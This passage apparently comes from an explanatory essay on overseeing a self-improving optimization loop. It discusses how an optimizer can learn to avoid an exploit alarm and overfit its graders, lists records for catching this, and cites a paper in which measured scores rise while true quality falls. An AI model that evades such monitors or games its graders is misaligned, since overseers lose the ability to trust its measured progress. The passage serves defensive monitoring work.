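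A gradual loss of detection power is harder to see, and the number of alarms is an unreliable measure of it. In the cost example, the alarm fires on 13.5% of candidates. This falls to 10.5% if the optimizer learns to avoid the alarm and detection drops from 80% to 20%, which is a serious failure. But it would also fall to 10.5% after a success, if detection stayed at 80% and the share of exploits dropped to 0.7%. Planting new exploits or randomly auditing approved candidates can distinguish the two cases.

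Four other records are cheap to keep:

- The pass rate at each attempt. A steep rise from the first to the third suggests that the optimizer is learning the gate.
- The gain on the final grader for changes accepted at each attempt. If third-attempt changes gain less than first-attempt ones, the retries are mostly improving the fit to the graders. Wahi does not report this comparison.
- The gap between the search's graders and the final grader, for each successive winner.
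- The current system's score against much older versions, as well as against its immediate predecessor.

The last record guards against slow decline. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that every step in a series of updates can raise the measured score while true quality falls. In its example, the grader gives no credit for correct answers that exceed a time limit. Over ten updates, the measured score can rise from 0 to 10 while the number of problems the system can actually solve falls from 20 to 10. No single comparison reveals the loss, but an evaluation with a longer time limit does. The paper recommends occasional larger evaluations. It is an open question how fast the decline can grow if the optimizer adapts to their schedule, which is a reason to vary the dates.
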